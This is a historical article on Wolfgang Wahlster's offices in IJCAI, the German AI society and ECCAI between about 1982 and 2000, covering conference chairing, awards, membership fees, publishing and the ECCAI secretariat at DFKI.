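# Wolfgang Wahlster's roles in European and international AI organizations

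## The AI associations and Wahlster's work for IJCAI, 1982–1999

Wolfgang Wahlster (born 1953) is a German computer scientist who works on programs that converse in ordinary language. He was chief executive of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) from 1996 to 2019. He also chaired the German AI society and the 1993 world AI conference, and later headed the federation of Europe's AI societies and the Association for Computational Linguistics, the international society for research on language and computing.

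### The associations

Most AI associations are national. Germany's is a branch of the general computing society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI). The best known is the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which began in 1979 as a scientific society and has since been renamed the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to the accounts and minutes that AAAI (1993) published in its magazine, it ran a national conference, a series of symposia and a programme of workshop grants, and held assets of about $7.3 million at the end of 1992. Foreigners could join for an extra $25 a year.

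The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) is not tied to any one country. A non-profit corporation, IJCAI Incorporated (IJCAII), runs it. According to IJCAI's own history, the corporation was founded in California in 1969, has a board of trustees that governs it, and held the conference every two years until it switched to an annual schedule in 2016. It sponsors each conference jointly with the host country's AI society or societies.

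By the start of the 1980s, Europe had several national AI societies but no common body. Wolfgang Bibel, a German logician who worked on automated deduction, the mechanical proving of theorems, took the initiative to create one. In the late 1970s, as EurAI recounted for his 80th birthday, he wrote to leading figures in European AI to argue for an association that would help them collaborate and make their work more visible abroad. The replies were overwhelmingly favourable. The European Coordinating Committee for Artificial Intelligence (ECCAI, now EurAI) was founded in July 1982 at a conference in Orsay, near Paris, with 282 registered attendees from 20 countries. The meeting approved the statutes that the organizers had drafted, and Bibel served as the first chair until 1986.

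EurAI's president wrote that account as a birthday tribute, and its claim that the association would not exist without Bibel should be read with that in mind. ECCAI's *About us* gives the same month and year for the founding, and describes the new body as a representative of the European AI community that aimed to promote the study, research and application of AI in Europe. This broad remit does not mention research funding or a common programme of work. In 1982 ECCAI was a way for societies to coordinate with one another.

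### From Hamburg to the IJCAII board

Wahlster was about 29 when ECCAI began, and none of these accounts mentions him having a role in its founding. According to DFKI's biography of him, *Prof. Dr. Dr. h.c. mult. Wolfgang Wahlster*, he worked on HAM-RPM, a natural-language dialogue project, at the University of Hamburg from 1978 to 1982, and then became professor of computer science at Saarland University in Saarbrücken. From 1985 he sat on the executive board of a large research programme on knowledge-based systems funded by the German Research Foundation. He was a visiting professor in Berkeley for part of 1987. When DFKI opened in 1988, he became one of its scientific directors.

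Wahlster's first office in an association was chair of the German AI society, from 1986 to 1988. IJCAI's *Former Trustees serving on the Executive Committee* lists him as a trustee from 1989 to 1999 and as conference chair of IJCAI-93.

Those two entries almost certainly refer to a single appointment, judging by the composition of the board. IJCAI's *Registration Brochure* (1995), for that year's conference in Montreal, lists seven trustees, all of whom held their seats because they were past, current or future conference or programme chairs. Raymond Perrault and Chris Mellish were the conference chair and programme chair for Montreal, and Michael Georgeff and Martha Pollack were to fill the same two posts in 1997. The remaining three, Bibel, Barbara Grosz and Wahlster, had chaired the conferences of 1989, 1991 and 1993.

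The dates of service in IJCAI's fuller list of trustees support this. Conference chairs in this period joined the board four years before their conference and left six years after it. Programme chairs also joined four years before, but left once their conference was over. IJCAI must therefore have chosen Wahlster for the 1993 conference by 1989, within about a year of the end of his term at the German society. Bibel, a fellow German, was then finishing a term as president of IJCAII and may have influenced the choice, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

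Bibel and Wahlster stayed close. Wahlster gave the laudatory speech when Darmstadt held a symposium for Bibel's 80th birthday in November 2018, according to the programme in TU Darmstadt's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

### What the chairs did, and IJCAI-93

The trustees governed the corporation and conferred its awards, while the conference chair and the programme chair divided responsibility for a single conference. PRICAI, IJCAI's sister conference for the Pacific Rim, has a similar division in writing. Under its *Bylaws (2)*, the general chair is responsible for the conference overall and heads the organizing committee. PRICAI's programme chair decides how papers are reviewed and accepted, and at least three reviewers must read each one. Although these are PRICAI's rules, the surviving announcements for IJCAI-93 fit them well.

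Researchers who wanted to present a paper had to send it by 1 November 1992 to Ruzena Bajcsy, the programme chair, at the University of Pennsylvania. Jean-Pierre Laurent of the Université de Savoie, who handled local enquiries, reminded them of the deadline in *6.0300 IJCAI* (Laurent, 1992) and gave the address of an automatic e-mail server from which people could get the calls for papers and the registration fees. Wahlster received the nominations for prizes.

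Donald Walker, IJCAII's secretary-treasurer since 1969, explained this part of the job in a call for nominations, *6.0139 IJCAI-93 Awards (1/98)* (Walker, 1992). It covered two prizes, one for research excellence and the Computers and Thought Award for scientists no older than 35. Nominators wrote to the conference chair in Saarbrücken by 1 December 1992, and a committee then chose the winners. The committee included all present and former trustees, the conference's advisory committee, the programme chairs of the last three conferences and past winners of the research and service awards. Wahlster therefore ran the process but was one of a few dozen people at most choosing the winners. Raymond Reiter, a Canadian logician, won the research prize, and Hiroaki Kitano of Japan won the Computers and Thought Award.

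Wahlster's influence over the awards grew after his conference. By 1995 he was on the five-member committee, chaired by Bibel, that recommended winners to the trustees. As a trustee, he also belonged to the board that made the final decision. That year Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, won the research prize, and Sarit Kraus and Stuart Russell shared the other prize.

IJCAI-93 met in Chambéry, in the French Alps, from 28 August to 3 September 1993. The French AI association co-sponsored and hosted it, with support from the French government and French companies, according to the University of the Aegean's catalogue entry for the proceedings, *IJCAI-93*. The entry does not list ECCAI among the sponsors. IJCAI, an international corporation, usually worked with a national society in this way, so Wahlster could run a world conference in Europe without the European federation formally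 taking part.

Bajcsy edited the two-volume proceedings. The contents listed in *13th IJCAI 1993*, on the computer science index dblp, suggest that the conference focused mainly on logic and knowledge representation, with large sections on machine learning, planning, natural language and systems of cooperating agents. Neural networks had a small section. One of the nine invited papers, by Nobuyuki Otsu, is somewhat relevant to Wahlster's later concerns. It described Real World Computing, a new research programme of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry and an example of a government setting a national direction for AI research. No evidence connects Wahlster to the choice of Otsu as a speaker.

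ML Anthology's *IJCAI 1993* counts 240 papers for the Chambéry conference, including invited ones. Figures for submissions and attendance are harder to find, so the acceptance rate can't be calculated. The next conference, in Montreal, received 1,112 submissions and accepted 249, or about 22%. Since the two programmes were of similar length, the conferences were probably similar in size, but the number of accepted papers is a poor guide to how many researchers submitted work to Chambéry.

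### Did Wahlster chair the board?

DFKI, Wahlster's employer, also lists him as chair of IJCAII's board of trustees from 1991 to 1993, but the office does not appear in IJCAI's own entry for him. The two sources seem to conflict, and IJCAI's would normally be the more reliable, since it is the body he is said to have headed.

IJCAI lists no head of its board before 1993, but other sources name at least two earlier presidents. TU Darmstadt lists Bibel as president from 1987 to 1989, and EurAI also mentions his presidency. AGE-WELL's *Alan Mackworth*, a biographical note from a Canadian research network, describes Mackworth, the 1985 conference chair, as a former president. The lack of an IJCAI listing for Wahlster is therefore very weak evidence that he did not hold the post.

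There is also some evidence in his favour, which comes from setting the terms of office side by side.

| Conference | Conference chair | Trustee | Head of the board | Source for the headship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJCAI-89 | Wolfgang Bibel | 1985–1995 | 1987–1989 | TU Darmstadt |
| IJCAI-91 | Barbara Grosz | 1987–1997 | none given | |
| IJCAI-93 | Wolfgang Wahlster | 1989–1999 | 1991–1993 | DFKI |
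| IJCAI-95 | Raymond Perrault | 1991–2001 | 1993–1997 | IJCAI |
| IJCAI-97 | Michael Georgeff | 1993–2003 | 1997–1999 | IJCAI |
| IJCAI-99 | Luigia Carlucci Aiello | 1995–2005 | 1999–2001 | IJCAI |

Bibel led the board for the two years before his conference, while Georgeff and Aiello led it for the two years after theirs. Perrault led it both before and after his, for twice as long as the others. The simplest explanation is that the rule changed in the mid-1990s from appointing the chair of the next conference to appointing the chair of the last one, and that Perrault stayed on to bridge the gap. Under the older rule, the chair of IJCAI-93 would have led the board from 1991 to 1993, the same years DFKI gives.

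IJCAI now calls Perrault a former "president" of the board, but in its 1995 brochure it called him "chair", the word that DFKI uses for Wahlster. The two titles could therefore refer to the same office.

Wahlster very probably chaired the board, though the only direct testimony comes from his own institute. A document from 1991–1993 naming him as chair would confirm this, but none has been found so far. The closest is Walker's call of July 1992, which Wahlster signs only as conference chair. That was the relevant title for someone collecting nominations, so the absence of a board title is only weak evidence against his having chaired the board. If he did, he had led an international AI body for two years before he took over ECCAI in 1996.

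### Two honours for service

AAAI elected Wahlster a Fellow in 1993. The title recognizes a small share of the field for sustained contributions. Non-Americans were also eligible, and Bibel had received it in 1990, according to Linköping University's *Dr. Wolfgang Bibel, Professor*. The citation, as reproduced by DFKI, praises Wahlster's pioneering research on dialog systems and also his "outstanding service" to the field. His research on dialog systems began in Hamburg and had already won him a German prize, the Fritz Winter Award, in 1991.

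The second half is not very specific. The Chambéry conference itself can't have been the reason for it, because AAAI's selection committee was in its final round of voting in March 1993 and expected to have the list of new Fellows in May, three months before IJCAI-93 opened. If the voters had particular service in mind, it was his term at the German society, his four years as a trustee or the preparations for the conference.

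Twenty years later IJCAI gave him its Donald E. Walker Distinguished Service Award. The trustees had created the award in 1979 to honour senior scientists for career-long contributions and service to AI. In 1993 it was still called the IJCAI Distinguished Service Award. It is now named after Walker, the secretary-treasurer who sent out the call for nominations in 1992 and died before the Montreal conference. Wahlster's citation, as quoted by DFKI, praises his "extensive service to the field of Artificial Intelligence", which largely restates the award's purpose and does not single out any one office.

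Bibel also has the award, according to EurAI's *Distinguished Service Award 2018* (2018), and Grosz received it in 2001, according to UMBC ebiquity's *Barbara Grosz*. The conference chairs of 1989, 1991 and 1993 have thus all won it. Each also had a distinguished research career, so the award cannot have recognized only long service, but IJCAI's trustees clearly valued the work of running a conference and then sitting on the board for another six years.

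## A proposed report to Europe's parliaments and the 1996 conference, 1994–1996

ECCAI's governing meeting is the General Assembly, where delegates of the member societies vote on the board, fees and conference sites. It met in Amsterdam on 11 August 1994, during ECCAI's biennial European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI). The agenda included ECCAI's relationship with the European Commission, the executive of the European Union. Walter Van de Velde, a Belgian delegate whom the assembly elected to the board that day, reported that the Commission "did not know ECCAI", according to the minutes in ECCAI (1994).

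The Commission did know about AI. Six of its 30 Networks of Excellence, groups of laboratories from different countries, worked on AI, and many topics in the fourth Framework Programme, the EU's multi-year research funding programme, implicitly included it. So European money was already reaching AI researchers without ECCAI's help. ECCAI was invisible in Brussels, even though its statutes provided for a sub-committee to coordinate and promote activities inside the European Community.

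### Wahlster's proposal and its American model

Wahlster suggested that ECCAI produce a report similar to AAAI's on AI's challenges for the 21st century and present it to the European Parliament and the national parliaments, to build up political opinion on the development of AI. He apparently spoke from the floor, since the German society's listed delegate was Ulrich Furbach. The minutes cover his idea in two sentences and record no decision on it.

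The American model was almost certainly Grosz and Davis's *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems* (1994). Barbara Grosz was then AAAI's president, and Randall Davis was president-elect. AAAI's magazine didn't print the report until September 1994, a month after the Amsterdam meeting, but AAAI had already sent a draft to its Fellows, and Wahlster had been one since 1993. He also knew members of the report committee. Ruzena Bajcsy was his programme chair for Chambéry, and Raymond Perrault and Martha Pollack sat with him and Grosz on the IJCAII board. AAAI's other policy report of the period, on the national information infrastructure (Weld, Marks and Bobrow 1995), came out a year too late to be the model.

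ARPA, the US Defense Department's research funding agency, was looking for an agenda for basic AI research. Two of its observers suggested a meeting, which AAAI organized in April 1994. AAAI asked its Fellows and officers which lines of research could bring both large scientific gains and military benefits within ten years.

Grosz and Davis started from the complaint that computers were everywhere but were rigid and hard to change. Faster machines would not cure this, they argued, because the missing ingredient was intelligence, and the country's competitiveness depended increasingly on handling information well. They described four kinds of system that would meet national needs:

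- simulations with realistic artificial people, for training crisis teams, for example
- assistants that find information and adapt to their user
- "project coaches" that remember why a design team made its decisions
- teams of robots for dangerous or tedious work

They expected limited versions of these systems within five years and full versions in ten to twenty. They identified seven areas of research that needed funding to make the systems possible, including machine learning, perception, planning and reasoning. Another of the seven, communication between people and computers combining speech, text, gestures and pictures, was close to Wahlster's work on dialogue systems.

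Their evidence that such investment pays off was fairly thin, but they chose it well for the audience. They pointed to DART, a planning system the US military had used to deploy to the Gulf in Operation Desert Shield, and quoted a former ARPA director's view that DART alone had justified everything the agency had spent on AI. They also compared AI with computer networks, which the government had backed since 1969 but were only then changing the economy. One success and one analogy make a case for patience, but they don't show that the seven areas were the right ones to fund. The report also asked for research outside any strategic plan.

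A European version would have faced more obstacles. ARPA had asked for advice and had a budget to spend on it, whereas no parliament had asked ECCAI for anything, and the money for European AI research came from Brussels and many national governments. According to the minutes, Wahlster aimed to win political support for AI. That didn't necessarily require a common European research agenda, but the American report was mainly a research agenda, so a close imitation would have contained one.

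### The report on AI in Europe

The next assembly met in Paris on 7 July 1995, with Wahlster as the German delegate. It agreed that ECCAI should coordinate a report on the future of AI in Europe, according to the minutes from ECCAI (1995). The plan called for a survey of AI country by country, an evaluation that would use existing successes to win support for more research, and suggestions for what to do next. Nicolaas Mars of the University of Twente in the Netherlands, ECCAI's treasurer, volunteered to coordinate the report. At the same meeting he became ECCAI's chairman, because Jean-Pierre Laurent no longer had time for the post. Mars was to have a detailed draft ready in April 1996, so that the societies could discuss it at ECAI-96 in August.

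The 1995 minutes do not connect this plan with Wahlster's suggestion or with any parliament. A connection with his suggestion is still likely, because the plan came only eleven months later and the second part has much the same purpose. The American example was also still in people's minds. Two of the contributors, Gams and Bratko (1996), noted in *AI in Eastern and Central Europe* that US reports had recommended an agenda for basic AI research.

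Matjaž Gams and Ivan Bratko, both of Ljubljana, covered Eastern Europe, Austria and Switzerland. Mars had sent contributors three pages of instructions, titled "The Future of Intelligent Systems in Europe", asking them to cover research, development, use, education, funding and obstacles. A summary was to go into ECCAI's report, and the longer version appeared in the Slovenian journal *Informatica*.

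The survey is surprisingly blunt for a document meant to help win support. Gams and Bratko wrote that it was not meant as another advertisement for AI, and they mentioned press reports of the field's "death". Most countries in the region had a few dozen AI researchers, usually in groups of two or three, though Austria had about 200. Governments in the former communist countries had cut basic research severely, which made EU programmes a substantial source of money. Slovenia alone had seven active EU projects. Most of the systems researchers built were prototypes that never reached daily use.

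A lobbyist could have cited some exceptions. Two Czech factories planned their production with a program called TEPRO, which saved them about six million koruna a year. Swissair had 15 people developing AI software and sold it to some 40 other airlines. But the main obstacles, according to the survey, were weak economies, a lack of interest from industry and managers' memories of promises AI suppliers had not kept. Politicians could have learned a good deal from the survey about the state of the field, but it contains no programme for them to vote on. The recommendations were to come in a later part of the report.

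A Hungarian contribution also survives, in expanded form, in *The State of the Art of Artificial Intelligence in Hungary in 1996* (Sántáné-Tóth, 1996). The original material had been ready for the ECCAI report in February, so at least some of the work was on schedule. The Hungarian paper sometimes differs from the regional survey. It gives 140,000 installations for Recognita Plus, a Hungarian program for reading printed text, while the survey gives 14,000. One of the figures probably has a zero missing or added by mistake.

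ECCAI probably never published the whole report. No published copy has turned up, and there is no sign that a parliament received a draft. The minutes of the August 1996 assembly, which was supposed to follow the societies' discussion of the draft, contain nothing about it. Those minutes are incomplete in places, but the minutes of the next four assemblies contain nothing about it either (ECCAI 1997, 1998, 1999, 2000). Wahlster chaired all four of those later assemblies, so he was well placed to revive the project if he still wanted it.

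### Choosing the papers for Budapest

Wahlster's main work for ECCAI in these two years was ECAI-96, the Budapest conference. The Amsterdam assembly had unanimously accepted the board's proposal to make him programme chair. This time he was in charge of choosing the papers, as Bajcsy had been for Chambéry.

Wahlster presented his committee in Paris in 1995, and the assembly approved it. The committee included Bibel, Sarit Kraus and Stuart Russell. Elisabeth André, a colleague from DFKI, coordinated the workshops, because Wahlster thought working with someone at the same institute would be easier. Seven of the committee's 35 members came from Eastern Europe and two from outside Europe. The member list in his call for papers, *6.1663, Calls* (1995), shows that those two were Russell, from the United States, and Robert Dale, from Australia. ECCAI evidently counted the two Israeli members as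 European, since Israel's society belonged to the federation.

Each paper went to two committee members, who each had to obtain a review. According to the ECCAI minutes (1996), 350 reviewers wrote about 1,000 reviews. Two reviews for each of the 456 submissions would make 912, so most of the rest were probably extra reviews that the committee ordered when a decision was tied. The members then met in Budapest on 9 and 10 March 1996 to settle the controversial cases. They accepted 133 papers and gave the best paper award to Murray Shanahan.

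Despite the seats on the committee, Eastern European researchers received only eight of ECCAI's 31 travel awards, though they made 47 of the 91 applications. Western Europeans received 21. ECCAI mostly gave the awards to people with a paper in the main conference, and only four of the eight Eastern winners had one.

ECCAI reported two years later that about 620 people had come to Budapest, slightly more than the 598 in Amsterdam. By April 1997 ECCAI had received 19,775 ECU from the organizers and expected another 7,891. (The ECU, or European Currency Unit, was an accounting currency that the euro replaced one for one.) Some of this may have been loan repayments, since the 1995 assembly had set aside up to 20,000 ECU for the organizers, but Wahlster reported a large surplus.

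### Papers sent to two conferences

The difficult part of the job was that many authors also sent the same paper to AAAI's conference. ECCAI had anticipated this problem. In 1994 some delegates wanted to move ECAI-96 to avoid a clash with AAAI, and by the following summer the two associations had agreed that, from 1996 onwards, AAAI would meet in late July and ECAI in late August. In 1996, however, AAAI met in Portland, Oregon, from 4 to 8 August, and ECAI's main programme began in Budapest four days later. PRICAI followed in Australia at the end of the month.

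ECCAI preferred authors to submit a paper to only one conference, but the 1995 assembly compromised by allowing them to submit to several if they stated in advance which one they would choose if more than one accepted it. Wahlster's call for papers that November required authors to declare other submissions on the title page and, if more than one conference accepted the paper, to withdraw it from all but one. This was looser than the compromise because authors did not have to state a preference and could wait for the results before choosing.

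Of the 456 submissions, 95 had also gone to another conference, 77 of them to AAAI. Researchers withdrew 16 papers that ECAI had accepted so they could present them elsewhere, which meant that ECAI's reviewers had written at least 32 reviews for papers that never appeared there. The withdrawals are poor evidence that researchers preferred the American conference or that it had more prestige, because the minutes do not include the number who had the same choice and picked Budapest.

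Wahlster told the 1996 assembly that ECAI had accepted 29% of its submissions, a lower rate than AAAI's 30% or PRICAI's 32%. AAAI (1996) counted 197 acceptances from 643 submissions, or nearer 31%. The ECAI figure is doubtful because the publisher's description of the proceedings, *ECAI 96* (1996), lists 133 papers, the same as the number of acceptances in the minutes. If 133 papers were left after the 16 withdrawals, the committee had originally accepted 149, or 33%, and ECAI was the least selective of the three. The lower figure is right only if the committee replaced the withdrawn papers with others. Either way, the three conferences were about equally hard to get into, which was a respectable result for ECAI.

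### "Downsizing ECCAI?" and the election

The General Assembly met in Budapest on 14 August 1996 to consider the conference results and a paper by Mars, "Downsizing ECCAI?". According to ECCAI's minutes, "Downsizing ECCAI?" mainly proposed that national societies pay a yearly fee from 1997. The board suggested 3 or 4 ECU for societies in EU countries and 40% of that for societies in EU-associated countries. Societies elsewhere would pay nothing, but ECCAI would no longer send them printed material.

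The minutes do not include Mars's reasoning, but the accounts he had presented a year earlier make it easy to guess. In 1994/95 ECCAI took in 15,600 ECU and spent 23,471. All but 600 ECU of the income was a loan repaid by the organizers of ECAI-94. ECCAI's only regular income was interest, and it depended on its conferences making a profit. One of the two British member societies had voted against continuing to pay for ECCAI's journal, *AI Communications*, because the society was short of money. ECCAI could charge its members or do less for them, and the assembly chose to charge them in 1997.

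The assembly voted for a new chairman before it discussed the paper. Mars had moved the election forward so that the votes could be counted during the discussion. According to ECCAI's 1997 minutes, the secretary missed parts of the debate on Mars's proposal while counting, and ECCAI later filled the gaps in the record from the notes of Wahlster, Mars's successor.

The two candidates were Wahlster and Carl Gustaf Jansson of Sweden. Both had attended board meetings as observers since the Paris assembly, which created the role to give possible board members some experience before this election. Wahlster had come first in the vote for observers, with 13 of the 28 votes to Jansson's six. In Budapest each candidate gave a presentation, and Wahlster won by 40 votes to 2, with two invalid votes.

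He had just run a well-attended conference and was the obvious choice. The margin is a poor measure of support for a European research policy, because the minutes do not record what either candidate proposed. Jansson still joined the board, beating Vadim Stefanuk of Russia by 21 votes to 20 in a run-off for the last seat. Mars handed the chairmanship to Wahlster at the same meeting.

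## Chair of ECCAI, 1996–2000

Wahlster took over a federation with savings but almost no regular income. In April 1997 ECCAI had about 59,000 ECU in the bank, a third of it from the Budapest conference, and planned to spend about 16,000 ECU that year. The only income in its annual budget was 8,000 ECU from a membership fee that the member societies had not yet agreed to pay.

### The membership fee

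The General Assembly approved a fee in Prague on 25 April 1997. According to ECCAI's minutes, 19 delegates held 40 votes on behalf of 23 societies. They voted 34 to 6 for a fee, and 30 to 8, with two void votes, for the proposed rates. Societies in EU countries and a few others in Western Europe would pay 3 ECU a year for each member. Societies in countries associated with the EU would pay 2 ECU, and the rest would pay nothing.

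A provisional list put 18 societies at the full rate and eight, mostly from Eastern Europe, at the reduced rate. Those eight now owed two-thirds of the full fee, instead of the 40% under the previous board's plan. Only the Russian and Ukrainian societies paid nothing.

Some delegates were confused about how the fee related to the cost of *AI Communications*, ECCAI's journal. ECCAI planned to buy every member two of the journal's four annual issues, at 2 ECU per member. For an assumed 4,000 members this came to 8,000 ECU, exactly what the budget expected from fees, so the fee looked a lot like a compulsory subscription. The board replied that the fee paid for eleven benefits and the journal was only one of them. But two of the eleven, a dissertation prize and a Fellows programme, did not exist yet, and another was a free link on a web server that received about 100 requests a day.

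Collecting the money was harder than approving the fee. By August 1999, after three rounds of collection, some societies still had not paid, even though their members used ECCAI's travel grants and conference discounts. The board called this "unsocial behavior", according to ECCAI's minutes of that year's assembly in Stockholm, and introduced sanctions. If a society had not paid by the end of one year, its members would lose all services in the next. If it had not paid after two years and had no convincing excuse, ECCAI would begin to expel it. The minutes for 2000 and 2001 record no expulsions.

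The German society had a different problem: it had so many members that a flat fee was a heavy burden. In 1998 the assembly asked the chairman of the incoming board to look for a solution with the Germans. That was Wahlster, who had chaired their society ten years earlier. In Stockholm the assembly adopted a sliding scale, with two abstentions and no votes against:

| Members of the society | Yearly fee |
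|---|---|
| Up to 300 | 3 euros each |
| 300 to 360 | 900 euros in total |
| 361 to 1,000 | 2.50 euros each |
| 1,000 to 1,250 | 2,500 euros in total |
| More than 1,250 | 2 euros each |

The lower rate applied to all of a society's members, not just those above the threshold. A society with 2,000 members therefore paid 4,000 euros instead of 6,000. The two fixed sums stopped a society's bill from falling as it grew. Without them, a society that went from 300 members to 301 would have paid about 750 euros instead of 900.

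ECCAI expected to lose roughly 2,500 ECU a year. One society with 2,000 members would account for 2,000 ECU of that, so most of the benefit probably went to a few large societies, almost certainly including the German one, to which Wahlster had an obvious tie. However, the assembly had asked for the talks, and delegates whose societies gained nothing allowed the result to pass. The new table has no reduced rates for Eastern Europe, and it is unclear from the minutes whether the old ones still applied.

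The fee worked as intended. The first draft of the 1998 budget had a deficit of 11,000 ECU, which the board promised to cut, and ECCAI ended that year with a small surplus.

### Journals and proceedings

ECCAI also saved money on publishing. In 1995 Wahlster had complained that *AI Communications* was an ambiguous mixture of magazine and journal, according to ECCAI's minutes from Paris. Georg Gottlob of Austria, who became editor in 1997, made it more of a scientific journal, with a larger editorial board whose area editors oversaw reviewing in their fields.

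Wahlster then negotiated a cheaper way to distribute the journal. In May 1999 ECCAI signed a contract with the publisher, IOS Press, that replaced members' free printed copies with online access. ECCAI paid 3,000 euros for up to 3,000 readers and one euro for each further reader. If that was an annual charge, as the one-year passwords suggest, the change saved about 5,000 euros a year, twice what the sliding scale cost. In 2001 the assembly was unhappy that the online journal had been unavailable for a long time, according to ECCAI's minutes.

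IOS Press also took over the ECAI proceedings from Wiley. The board had approached two other publishers, but Springer set conditions that ECCAI found hard to meet and Morgan Kaufmann did not respond. IOS Press's price in 1998 was 18 ECU a copy, 40% less than before, according to ECCAI's minutes from Brighton. The final contract covered three conferences and lowered the price to 16 euros for a 700-page volume.

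The *Electronic Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* (ETAI) was a more original venture. Erik Sandewall of Linköping University in Sweden proposed it at the Budapest conference in 1996. ECCAI's board chose the name in November and accepted a detailed plan in January 1997, as Sandewall wrote on the ETAI website a year later.

ETAI reversed the usual order of reviewing and publishing. An author first placed a paper in an approved online archive, and this counted as publication. The archive had to keep the paper available and unchanged for at least 20 years. Other researchers then discussed the paper on the journal's website under their own names. Confidential referees decided whether the journal would accept it only after this discussion. Anyone could read ETAI for free, and authors kept their copyright, according to ETAI's *Aims & Scope*.

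The journal needed no money from ECCAI at the start, and by 1998 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences was paying to print a paper edition. Sandewall had the idea and did most of the work. Wahlster's board backed the plan within five months of taking office, and he joined the committee that set the journal's policy. By 2003 he was scientific editor-in-chief, according to ETAI's *Our Formal Organization*. The journal's success is harder to judge, because in 1999 ECCAI reported rising submissions and an article in *Nature* about the reviewing process but did not give the number of papers.

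### The dissertation award and the Fellows

ECCAI first gave its dissertation award in Stockholm on 3 August 1999, to Paolo Liberatore of the University of Rome La Sapienza for a thesis on *Compilation of Tractable Problems*. According to ECCAI's *1998 AI Dissertation Award*, the prize was 1,500 euros, which had to cover the winner's trip to the ceremony. The board had proposed 2,500 ECU a year earlier. Candidates had to belong to a member society and to have defended their thesis at a European university. ECCAI's *1999 AI Dissertation Award* names the next winner as Dieter Fox of Bonn, for work on how mobile robots determine their position. Silvia Miksch, Wahlster's vice-chair from Austria, ran the scheme. EurAI still invites nominations for the award.

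The Fellows programme also began in 1999. Like AAAI's title, it rewards sustained contributions, but specifically to AI in Europe. These contributions usually span at least ten years after a doctorate. Service to ECCAI, its member societies or the wider field also counts.

The board elected the first 27 Fellows itself because the new programme had no Fellows yet to choose them. It mainly considered three overlapping groups: former programme chairs of ECAI, former chairs of ECCAI, and Europeans who were already Fellows of AAAI.

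Wahlster must have been one of them, since VideoLectures' *Wolfgang Wahlster* dates his fellowship to 1999. He therefore received an honour from a board that he chaired. He qualified both as programme chair of ECAI-96 and as an AAAI Fellow, distinctions that he had gained years before the fellowship programme existed and that his own board had not awarded. The board had presented the three criteria to the assembly in 1998, a year before using them.

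This makes favouritism unlikely, though it does not remove the conflict of interest. Wahlster's board both wrote and applied the criteria, and two of the three rewarded people for holding office in ECCAI or its conference. The word "mainly" also left the board some discretion. If the board elected everyone who qualified, it had no real choice about Wahlster, but the minutes do not record the number of candidates or whether he stepped aside when his name came up. The board could have avoided the problem by making its serving members wait a year, and he would very probably have become a Fellow anyway.

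Later elections had more safeguards. A committee of six Fellows and the ECCAI chair took over the selection. Under rules reproduced in *ECCAI Fellow* (De Giacomo, 2012), a third of the committee's members changed after two years, and Fellows could make up no more than 3% of the societies' total membership. A member society or two Fellows from different countries could nominate someone, and each nomination needed three letters of reference. Five people became Fellows in 2000 and eight in 2001. The programme is still running, and EurAI (2026) announced that year's new Fellows.

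### The secretariat at DFKI

ECCAI's office moved to DFKI when Wahlster became chairman. Sigrid Herzog ran it from Kaiserslautern as part of her job at the institute. The web server was in Saarbrücken, and DFKI later also paid for the webmaster, Renato Orsini.

Putting the office at the chairman's institution had a precedent. In 1995 Jean-Pierre Laurent, then chairman, told the assembly that the chairman should provide the secretariat and ECCAI should pay for it. He estimated the cost at about 100 ECU for one day's work a week, and the year's budget set aside 6,200 ECU. Mars accordingly ran the office from Twente. The practice was fairly recent, since before 1995 Susan Struthers had run the secretariat for nine years from a research institute in Trento, Italy, including the year when Laurent was chairman and worked in France.

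Under Wahlster, ECCAI stopped paying for its secretariat and budgeted nothing for it in 1997 and 1998. At the 1995 price, this saved more than a third of ECCAI's planned spending for 1997. DFKI's help therefore mattered about as much to ECCAI's finances as the fee did in its first year.

It also made ECCAI dependent on DFKI, whose chief executive was Wahlster himself. Herzog's office handled the federation's correspondence, and a DFKI server hosted its website. In 1999 Wahlster thanked DFKI for its donation. DFKI presumably gained some prestige and contacts, but there is no sign that it gained money or control over decisions. In 1998 the assembly turned down a German proposal, voting 28 to 15 to let the Greek society organize ECCAI's next summer school instead of a group from Dortmund.

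The more practical risk was that the free service could end with Wahlster's term. The minutes of his last assembly contain no plan to replace the service.

### Brighton and the re-election

ECAI-98 took place in Brighton, England, in August 1998. About 550 people came, compared with 620 in Budapest. The conference made a smaller surplus than planned. Henri Prade, the programme chair, reported 158 papers from 456 submissions. The submission figure is exactly the same as for Budapest, so someone may have copied the old one by mistake.

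Prade was pleased with the standard of the papers but worried that more of them came from countries traditionally strong in AI and fewer from Eastern Europe and small countries. He gave no figures in the minutes, so the size of the change is unclear. ECCAI had paid for 40 travel awards for Brighton, nine more than for Budapest, but travel awards help people attend and do little to get papers accepted. The problem outlasted Wahlster's chairmanship. To raise Eastern European participation in the 2002 conference, ECCAI planned to have reviewers comment on papers before submission.

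The assembly in Brighton also elected a new board. According to a press release from Wahlster's university, Universität des Saarlandes' *Prof. Wahlster einstimmig zum Präsidenten des ECCAI wiedergewählt* (1998), the delegates of ECCAI's 27 member societies unanimously re-elected him president for 1998–2000, and ECCAI represented more than 7,000 AI researchers and developers at the time.

ECCAI did have 27 member societies, but the minutes show that only 23 had a delegate or proxy at the meeting. Each of the 44 votes could include up to six names for six seats on the board, and 42 included Wahlster's. That was the most of the seven candidates, ahead of Miksch and Kris Van Marcke of Belgium with 38 each, but it was not unanimous. The delegates may have confirmed him as chairman in a separate vote, which would explain the word "unanimous", but the minutes don't record one.

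The figure of 7,000 is more doubtful. ECCAI budgeted for 4,000 copies of its journal in 1997, and the 12,000 ECU in fees it expected for 1998 matches 4,000 members paying the full rate. The higher figure might include members of societies that paid nothing or had not paid yet. Societies also had a reason to report few members because ECCAI charged per member, though ECCAI itself benefited from a high count when it wanted to look important. In 1999 Wahlster told the assembly that ECCAI represented more individuals than any other AI umbrella society in the world. This could be true with either figure, since few federations of AI societies existed.

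### Brussels and the handover

The last of the eleven benefits Wahlster presented in 1997 was representing AI researchers in the EU and other bodies that shaped European research policy. It was the closest of the eleven to his 1994 proposal. The board made one member responsible for EU contacts, first Walter Daelemans and later Van Marcke.

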